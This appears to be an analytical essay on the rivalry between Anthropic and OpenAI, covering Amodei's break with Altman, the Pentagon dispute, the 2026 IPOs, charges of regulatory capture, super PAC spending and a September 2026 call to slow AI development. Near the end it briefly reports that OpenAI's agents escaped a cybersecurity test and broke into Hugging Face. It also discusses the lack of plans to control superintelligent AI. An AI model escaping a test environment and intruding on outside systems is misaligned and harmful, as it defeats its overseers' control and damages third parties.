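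Kevin Roose gave more detail in The Atlantic in September 2026, after interviewing more than 150 people. According to Long Yue's Chinese summary of his report, *A Rupture That Changed the AI Landscape*, five people told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever devised a "Countries Plan" to auction rights to OpenAI's future AGI among the United States and other major powers. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it now and use the money. Amodei replied by email in December 2017 that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. The idea lapsed once Microsoft became an investor.

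OpenAI denies part of this. A spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country. Both descriptions could fit the same conversations, since an international project looks much like a sale if governments pay for it and expect to get the technology. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast about the New Yorker's investigation of Altman, also discusses the plan as a national security concern.

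Brockman and Sutskever were predicting what governments would do, and Amodei was predicting what an auction would cause, so they could disagree without questioning each other's honesty. Amodei seems to have kept his view when it became expensive. In a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang, transcribed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that Anthropic had cut off access to its models in China, which cost it several hundred million dollars when that was a significant part of its revenue.

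### Who ran what, and who got the credit

Other disputes were about power inside the company. In 2017 Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of what each employee had contributed, and between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff then lost their jobs. Amodei thought the firings needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman accepted. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had told the two men they could fire him as chief executive if he did a bad job. The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, but people with that power are arguably in charge.

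The worst fight was over language models. Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him out. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons to exclude Brockman, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. This mortified Radford, who felt that the executives were using him in a proxy war. Altman and Brockman gave way.

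Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. He told people that Altman underplayed his role, and he was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast after contributing less to it than he had. In 2018, Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei learned it was for a meeting with Barack Obama that he hadn't been invited to. When Altman agreed to make him vice president of research in 2019, the email to the board said that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that he had agreed not to denigrate projects others wanted to back.

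A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. He said another executive had told him. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him. In March 2020 he asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic processes to get her way, and Altman, who had seen the review in advance, called it "tough but fair".

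Some of these fights also mattered for safety. Whoever controlled the language project had a large say in what OpenAI built and how carefully, so anyone who distrusted Brockman's judgement had a good reason to keep him out. Safety concerns don't explain Amodei's anger over the meeting with Obama or the podcast.

Amodei was meanwhile keeping a record of occasions when he believed Altman had misled him, two of which appear in Long's summary. During the private test of GPT-3, Altman sent him a list of approved customers, and Amodei later said he had found a longer one. The other occasion concerned the promise in OpenAI's charter that, if a safety-conscious project got close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Amodei wanted to make sure that Microsoft, then negotiating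 a $1 billion investment, could not block a merger with such a project. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree, and Amodei did not take his word for it.

Amodei's notes were among the documents behind the New Yorker's investigation in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's description of the memos by Amodei, Sutskever and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's notes are not neutral, because he was already competing with his colleagues for rank when he wrote them, but he had no company of his own to promote at the time.

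### Why Amodei left

Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which do safety research and prepare society for AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He, Daniela and nearly a dozen others left within weeks.

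Both sides were gracious in public. In OpenAI's announcement of 29 December (OpenAI, 2020), Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". The announcement also quoted Amodei's farewell to the staff, in which he said that they shared the goal of safe AGI and that everyone in the field had to work together. OpenAI expected Amodei's new project to do more research and less product development. Roose describes a less friendly parting at the leavers' final staff meeting, where OpenAI removed seven people from the video call and locked their laptops remotely after the policy director, Jack Clark, typed "I love you all".

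The Amodeis have since explained the decision in different ways. Daniela told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something". Dario said in an interview reported by NDTV that OpenAI talked a lot about building AI the right way, but he wasn't convinced it was seriously committed to doing so. He was harsher in the Bloomberg interview in June 2026. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI over safety, but that such disagreements were "not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he left because he could not trust people whose stated values he thought were false.

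Even by Amodei's own account, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI for reasons beyond safety. His former colleagues say he also wanted more credit, a higher position and less involvement from Brockman, which his account omits. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* concluded from Hagey's report that there was plenty of evidence for the safety explanation, but that the break also went deeper than ideology.

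Amodei's distrust of Altman long predates June 2026, when he had an obvious interest in calling Altman dishonest because both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Murati and Sutskever came to share that distrust. Fortune (2025), citing the journalist Karen Hao's work, reports that Sutskever said Altman shouldn't have his "finger on the button" for AGI. Distrust is probably the best single explanation for the departure. That distrust grew out of both kinds of dispute, and even Amodei may not know how much each contributed.

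### Four years of racing

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 and held it back for safety research. In mid-November OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told his staff to release a competing product as fast as possible, and they launched ChatGPT on 30 November. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to Reuters, whose report Daily Sabah published as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI officials had earlier considered releasing a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rumours may have brought the launch forward by three or four months.

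Each company has copied the other since then. Around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, after he saw OpenAI succeed with them. A year later Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, became popular, and OpenAI put more of its own effort into coding and business customers. Relations had already worsened after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, because the directors had briefly asked Amodei about merging the two labs under his leadership. Many OpenAI employees were furious when they found out.

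### Advertisements and a photograph

By early 2026 the two men were attacking each other openly. Anthropic had an internal strategy of presenting itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and Amodei compared them to tobacco companies when talking to colleagues. He called Brockman's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political committee "evil", and likened the lawsuit between Musk and Altman to the fight between Hitler and Stalin.

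In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that attacked ads in chatbots. They didn't name OpenAI, which had decided to put ads in its own. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused Anthropic of "doublespeak", according to Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. He also said the commercials misrepresented OpenAI's plans.

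People can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot that people ask for advice should earn money from advertisers. Amodei argued in the Bloomberg interview that advertising rewards a company for keeping people's attention as long as possible, as social media does. A defender of advertising could say that it pays for people who can't afford a subscription. People could check Altman's complaint that the commercials were inaccurate against OpenAI's product, but his other remarks were about Anthropic's honesty. Amodei's argument has substance, though his company gave up little by making it, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses while OpenAI depends much more on consumers.

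Later that month both men attended an AI summit in New Delhi. At the end, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi and the technology executives on stage joined hands and raised them, but Amodei and Altman, who were standing next to each other, awkwardly touched elbows instead. The video went viral. When Chang asked Amodei about it in June, he said the organisers had changed the line-up at the last minute and then suddenly ordered everyone to hold hands, though Chang pointed out that everyone else had managed to do it.

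### The Pentagon dispute

The two companies next clashed over military use of AI. Anthropic was already working with the US military, which used Claude as part of a targeting system in its operations in Iran. But the company wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and it failed to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own agreement to do classified work. Anthropic sued the Trump administration after the Pentagon barred it from doing business there.

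On 27 February Amodei wrote to his employees that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "safety theater", and called many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". He said the events fitted a pattern of behaviour he had often seen from Altman. The memo leaked the following week, and Amodei apologised publicly for its tone.

The dispute raised the question of whether a company that sells AI to an army should be able to forbid uses that the government wants to keep open. One argument is that elected governments, not executives, should decide how a country fights. Another is that surveillance law predates systems that can read everything, so a supplier's refusal may be the only limit in practice. The phrase "safety theater" was partly about this question, because it implied that OpenAI's safeguards would not work, but most of the memo's quoted language was about the character of OpenAI's leaders.

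Coverage of the feud mostly gave little detail about the Pentagon dispute. Hagey's article and the Reuters report both mention it without saying which uses Anthropic had refused. Goldman used it to raise a different policy question, whether a few executives and officials should hold so much power over AI, and mentioned autonomous weapons and surveillance only in a separate news item further down. These articles were about a rivalry, so reporters covering defence may well have explained the dispute better.

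The Bloomberg interview suggests that some of the narrowing happens afterwards, in how other outlets report an interview. Chang and Amodei spent more than eleven minutes on military use and Amodei's limits on it, and less than three on why he left OpenAI and what happened on stage in New Delhi. Yet Business Today's report (2026) opened with his departure and directed readers to another of its stories, about the New Delhi incident.

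### The race to go public

Both companies then tried to be first to sell shares on the stock market. The first to list could influence how investors value AI companies and help establish its chief executive as the industry's leading voice. Advisers expected OpenAI to move first, but Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially with US regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later. Altman told CNBC that he didn't want to rush. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that he had clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready in time, and that he had told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could.

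The companies also argued about how to count revenue. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue, including the partner's share. OpenAI subtracts Microsoft's share before it reports its own revenue. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and OpenAI's gives $80. OpenAI told investors that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic answered that it is the seller and the cloud companies are only its distributors, so gross revenue is the right measure.

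Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion that Musk's SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its shares closed the first day at $97, valuing the company at about $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan (2026) in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*.

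By August, the two men had started to sound more alike. Fortune (2026) noted that both had softened their warnings about jobs as the listings approached. Amodei had said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work, but now he called it a multiplier of output. He also wrote that the public's dislike of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies and governments, decades in the making, and he did not blame any individual executive. Two months earlier, he had told Chang that some of the people building AI were much less trustworthy than others.

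### Does the rivalry make AI safer?

Amodei thinks competition can improve safety through what he calls a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a good practice and others copy it because they admire it or would look bad if they didn't. His main example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. He says its publication gave people at other companies permission to argue for similar steps, according to The Decoder. He also says other labs took up interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, after Anthropic did. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes tested each other's models for safety, so the feud hasn't ended all cooperation.

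The examples are plausible, but most of them come from Amodei, and the measures required fairly little sacrifice. A lab can publish a policy or hire interpretability researchers without giving up its place in the market. Delaying a strong model requires a much larger sacrifice, and labs have a worse record of doing it. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, and OpenAI responded to a rumour about it by launching ChatGPT early. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By March 2026, Goldman reports, Anthropic had revised its scaling policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back a model just because it didn't yet know how to make the model safe.

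Anthropic's restraint with its Mythos model is the best evidence on the other side. Amodei said in June that the company had withheld the model from public release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and that withholding it had hurt Anthropic commercially. In the same interview he said that Anthropic was "very far ahead" on model quality. A company with a big lead can wait without falling behind, but that gives every company a reason to get a big lead first. Amodei himself argues that Anthropic needs to be the leading company so that it can pull the others along.

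Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Trust alone can't solve this, because a lab gains by racing even when it is sure its rival will slow down. The labs would need an enforceable agreement.

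But a lab whose leaders fear catastrophe might prefer slowing down together to winning. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such a lab values a joint slowdown at 10, racing while its rival slows at 8, both racing at 4, and slowing alone at 0. If it thinks its rival will keep a promise to slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Slowing is better only if *q* is more than two thirds. This example illustrates why the personal history matters most for people who are sincere about the danger. If Amodei doubts that Altman would keep such a promise, he has a reason to race even if both men would rather slow down together.

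Outside inspectors could make up for some of the missing trust. Amodei instead proposes that labs that trust one another agree on standards and leave the others little choice but to follow. He said he trusts Hassabis, whom he has known for fifteen years. The plan resembles Hedley's coalition from 2017, except that OpenAI, which was going to coordinate that coalition, would now be under pressure from the new one. This approach might work for standards that customers and governments can see, but it is less promising for a slowdown, because a lab that stays out can use the time to catch up.

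Most of the obstacles to slowing down would remain even if the two men were close friends. Axios points out that about 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that American labs and officials fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. Both men also supported slowing down in September 2026 despite their rivalry. The rivalry has probably encouraged safety measures that demand little of the labs and made more demanding ones harder to agree on, but the financial stakes and competition with China would make it hard for any two labs to agree on those.

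## The charge that warnings serve the companies that make them

Amodei and Altman both warn that AI could kill everyone, and both have raised tens of billions of dollars to build it. Critics often conclude that the warnings are good for business. This is motive attribution, in which a critic responds to a claim by naming what the speaker supposedly gains from it instead of testing it. Some critics think the warnings advertise AI. Others think the warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, or help big companies get rules that shut out smaller ones. These charges need different evidence, and some conflict.

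### How a warning could pay

The advertising charge holds that AI labs gain by exaggerating the danger of AI, because an AI able to wipe out humanity must be very capable, and customers and investors pay more for capable AI. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects the charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, but describes its reasoning: a system clever enough to exterminate humanity could surely do a company's office work.

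Investors may well think like that. Customers have less reason to, because the doom camp fears that an AI won't do what its owner wants, which is a reason not to buy one. But warnings do attract attention. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, which got the model far more press than it would otherwise have had. Critics called this a stunt, and OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. We can't infer from the press coverage whether OpenAI wanted it.

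The distraction charge adds a motive to the complaint that extinction crowds out other news. It holds that the labs would rather talk about a catastrophe that may never come than face rules on plagiarism or water use, which would cost them money now. This works only if talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, and Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect when they tested survey respondents. Legislators might respond differently because their time in session is limited.

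Alexander thinks the most popular charge is regulatory capture, in which rules meant to serve the public end up protecting the companies they govern. The charge has four premises: warnings lead to rules, the rules burden small companies more than large ones, large companies gain more from weaker competition than they pay to comply, and large companies issue the warnings for that reason.

Suppose a safety law costs every company it covers $5 million a year. A lab with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.05% of its revenue, while a start-up with $10 million pays half. The lab might gladly pay if the law drives a few competitors out of business. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and a company just over the line pays 1%. The charge therefore depends largely on which companies a law covers, which anyone can look up.

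A 2025 paper in *AI & Society* argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to regulatory capture, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. One plausible reason is that regulators would depend on the labs to explain their own systems. The risk of capture is a good reason to watch how such rules are written, but it exists whether or not the danger from AI is real.

### Huang against Amodei

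Jensen Huang made the best-known version of the charge at a trade fair in Paris in June 2025, where he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. According to Huang, Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs.

Amodei answered on a podcast at the end of July that it was an "outrageous lie" to say he wants to control the industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). He said it made him very angry when people called him a doomer. His father had died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within three or four years, so he felt he knew the harm slow progress does. Nvidia replied that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source"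 would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Anthropic said Amodei had asked for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too.

Amodei seems right that he never said only Anthropic should build AI. But he does want Anthropic to lead the industry, and Huang, who sells chips to all the labs, could fairly object to that. Huang would have had a stronger case if he had attacked that goal instead.

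The two men also had a commercial dispute. Anthropic supported strict controls on exports of advanced chips, which cost Nvidia sales in China and handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Each company's stated principle matched its commercial interest. The companies also shared some interests, since Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

In early 2026 Huang was still complaining. The Star's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports him saying that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative" that scared people away from investing in AI. If he is right, the warnings are bad advertising. They could hurt the industry as a whole while helping the company that makes them, but Anthropic needs investors at least as much as its rivals do.

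### Sacks, Clark and the start-ups

In October 2025 Jack Clark, who had co-founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, published an essay comparing people to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair. Clark wrote that with AI, the light shows real creatures, and that he was optimistic about the technology but also deeply afraid of it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

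Sacks didn't say which of Clark's observations about AI models was false. His claim about start-ups was more specific, and Amodei answered it a week later. Amodei said that damaging start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers, and that the California law the company had just supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The customer argument is weaker than the exemption, because a company can value start-ups that buy its models and still want fewer start-ups that train their own.

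Other investors had been making the argument about start-ups for years. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, Andreessen wrote that some chief executives wanted a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competition. A year later Y Combinator, which Garry Tan runs, organized a letter from more than a hundred start-ups opposing California's first big AI safety bill. The start-ups objected to making developers liable for what other people do with their models.

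The objection that a law would hurt small companies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A law can hurt them even if everyone who asked for it was sincere, and a big company's support doesn't make a law worse if the law does small companies no harm.

Some critics still start with who benefits, though. In 2026, two former White House advisers, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, proposed that Congress require independent audits of AI developers' safety claims. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* accused Anthropic of presenting regulatory capture as bipartisan wisdom and called the sentence about audits "the whole game". Whether audits would protect Anthropic depends on which companies would need them and how much they would cost.

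### Three replies to the charge

Alexander thinks all of these stories are clearly false. He argues first that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. He also points to Hinton and Bengio, and to people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives".

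This is good evidence that the fear did not begin as marketing. Alexander overstates the comparison when he writes "just as", because he gives no comparable figure for company staff. AI safety work outside the companies is also less separate from them than he suggests. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who have funded a good deal of it, were early investors in Anthropic. But most of the academics in the survey had no such tie, and Kokotajlo and Coxon acted against their own financial interests.

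The independent experts matter because their warnings can be evidence even when a company's warning is not. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous enough to cause extinction. If Amodei would warn about the danger whether or not it was real, his warning gives her no reason to raise or lower her estimate. But if a professor with nothing to sell is three times as likely to issue the warning if the danger is real as if it isn't, her odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, or 25%. A speaker's interest is a reason to ignore his testimony and look for better evidence, which people who stop after naming the interest haven't done.

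Alexander's second argument is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he, Yudkowsky and others debated how to deal with superintelligence. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped rival organisations could be made to cooperate. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

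So they didn't invent the fear to sell a product, but they could still have learned to use it, or to adjust how strongly they express it. Both men softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares, which suggests that self-interest does affect what they emphasise. But this softening also counts against the charge that the warnings are advertising, since alarming claims about AI's power should have been most valuable at that time. Their warnings about catastrophe, however, grew louder in the same period, and some critics called them a "psy op".

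His last argument is that if the plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". This argument has some merit. A company that tells the government its product might kill everyone can't control the government's response, which could include a ban. That is a strange risk to take just to impose some extra compliance costs on competitors.

But a company can benefit from its warnings without having plotted to. If it expects regulation anyway, helping to write the rules may be cheaper than fighting them. Anthropic also sells mostly to businesses, which may prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution. So I think the argument weakens the claim of a conspiracy to frighten the world, but not the more ordinary suspicion that Anthropic's principles have been good for Anthropic.

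### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how sincere and selfish people can end up supporting the same law. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because legal sellers had to close for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers gave them money. Neither group had to deceive the other or even talk to it.

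Andreessen borrowed the idea in his 2023 essay, casting people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who want protection from competition as the bootleggers. He warned that the bootleggers usually win. That may be a fair prediction about how laws turn out, but a bootlegger's profits can't settle whether the Baptists were right about alcohol.

A person can also sincerely fear AI and profit from warning about it. Somebody who fears AI and thinks careful people should build it first may start a lab, as Amodei did. He then attracts researchers who share his fear and customers who value his caution. People who share his fear but think nobody should build AI don't start labs, so they don't make the money that would lead others to question their motives. The industry therefore selects for people whose sincere beliefs happen to be profitable, and their profit is poor evidence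 that they are faking.

The boom camp has its own Baptists, who believe that faster AI will save lives, and its own bootleggers, who stand to profit from it. Nvidia, worth $4.5 trillion in early 2026, would sell fewer chips if AI slowed down. It also gains from open-source AI, which brings in more developers who need chips. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. A New York Times investigation in November 2025 found that Sacks still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest.

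This camp does worse on Alexander's three tests than the one he defends. Some independent experts, including Narayanan and Kapoor, share its doubts about catastrophe. But Huang has sold chips since the 1990s and Andreessen was a technology investor long before ChatGPT, so neither has a record of praising AI from before he could profit from technology. The plot also wouldn't be dumb, since companies routinely lobby for fewer rules on their own business. None of this makes Huang wrong about extinction, but people who dismiss Amodei because of his interests should dismiss Huang too.

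### Which laws the companies supported

The companies' conduct is better evidence about this charge than their motives are. If Anthropic wanted rules that would drive small competitors out of business, it would presumably have supported laws that cover those competitors.

| Measure | Who it covered | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Asked for changes, then gave it cautious support | Opposed it | The governor vetoed it |
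| Federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | State governments | Opposed a ten-year ban | Wanted federal rules to override state ones | Failed twice in Congress |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Supported it | Wanted companies to be able to comply through federal or European rules | Became law |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Supported the final version | Became law |

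All three state measures left ordinary start-ups alone. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Anthropic's record on state legislation fits the capture charge badly. Before supporting SB 1047, Anthropic asked California to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit the state's power to penalise companies before any harm occurred. Those changes made the bill less demanding for Anthropic itself. In 2025 Clark complained that the RAISE Act's fines could hurt smaller companies, which the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, denied. A company trying to burden its competitors with regulation would be unlikely to ask for less of it. The record fits a different criticism better, that Anthropic warns of catastrophe and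 then asks for fairly gentle rules.

Some of the worry about start-ups is still reasonable. After Newsom signed SB 53, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs acknowledged that the law took account of start-ups' needs, but said that regulating how companies develop AI could still push them out of the market. A start-up that succeeds will eventually cross the threshold, and a later legislature could lower it. Those are reasons to watch the thresholds, though so far they are set well above the companies that Tan and Andreessen say they want to protect.

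### What the camps spent on the 2026 midterms

Both camps also tried to elect people who agreed with them, mainly through super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and they report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

Leading the Future, the boom camp's main network, started in August 2025. It wants a single national rulebook, a phrase the news site NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. The FEC (2026) filing for its first months shows $50.3 million in receipts. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network's money, reports that nearly all of this came from Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Andreessen and Horowitz later doubled their gifts to $25 million each, matching the Brockmans' combined total.

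Brockman's funding of Leading the Future is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) explains that the group's backers believe regulation entrenches incumbents. OpenAI is one of the biggest incumbents, yet Brockman, its president, paid to fight the rules that supposedly protect it. He may expect national rules to suit OpenAI better, but he evidently doesn't think state safety laws benefit the company.

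The Public First network, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says it has given $40 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it is used to influence elections. Amodei's own $1 million gift has no such limit, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) notes. He and his Anthropic colleagues had together given about $3.2 million by the summer, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

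Anthropic's money can't pay for campaign ads, but it can allow Public First Action to spend more of other donors' money on them. Tax law bars a nonprofit of this kind from making election work its primary activity, which people usually take to mean that election work must stay below half of its spending, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains. If Public First Action spends $40 million from other donors, it can put just under $20 million into elections. If it also spends $40 million from Anthropic on public education, its total spending rises to $80 million and the limit rises to just under $40 million.

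The filings don't show who paid for the ads, because the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors. It said in June that it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). At that point, Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. The donors the super PACs name include employees of Anthropic's competitors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists $250,000 from Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind and $5,000 from Dillon Bowen of OpenAI. It would be odd for them to fund a scheme to shut out their own employers.

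By early December, Leading the Future had spent $37.6 million in 50 races. Public First's Democratic committee had spent $18.5 million, according to Transformer. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* puts spending by Public First's Republican committee at $7.9 million. Other groups that favor regulation also spent money. Gage's count, from three days after the election, gives $27.9 million for the boom camp and $44.4 million for its various opponents, so which side spent more depends on the count and on which groups are included.

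Public First spent about $15 million, more than half of its $26.4 million, supporting Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. In June he came second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law but hadn't attracted the same attacks, as WYSU (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores telling The Intercept afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

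Both networks then became more careful. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The candidate Leading the Future backed most heavily in the general election was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. It spent $5.2 million on her over the year, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First helped unseat Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, but Rhett Marques, whom it had backed in an Alabama primary, lost in November.

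The networks' win rates don't mean much. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Lieu's website. But a committee can get a good record by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency committee that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 of its safe races but only 10 of its 18 competitive ones.

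It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the losses. Democrats took both the House and the Senate (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), so Republicans in close races tended to lose regardless of who paid for their ads. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records favorable to AI, but that means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats did too. The clearest votes were on data centres themselves. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

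## September 2026, when rivals agreed to slow down

In the second week of September 2026, after a resignation, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said publicly that AI development should slow down. Earlier that year Musk had asked a court to remove Altman from OpenAI, and Amodei had told his staff that many of Altman's comments were lies.

### The Coxon resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, quit on Monday 7 September, according to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), though Axios dates the resignation to the Tuesday. Coxon wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His warning drew 142 million views on X alone, according to Axios.

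It is unclear how much he had seen. Axios calls him a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, but Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says he worked there for three years. The longer figure may include his time at OpenAI.

Coxon's account carried more weight because a senior colleague backed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and kept his job, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the odds of that happening in the next decade above 10%. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control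 the risks.

Axios pointed out that Amodei had been giving similar warnings for years. But Washington was already nervous, because in July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within about a day of Coxon's posts, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

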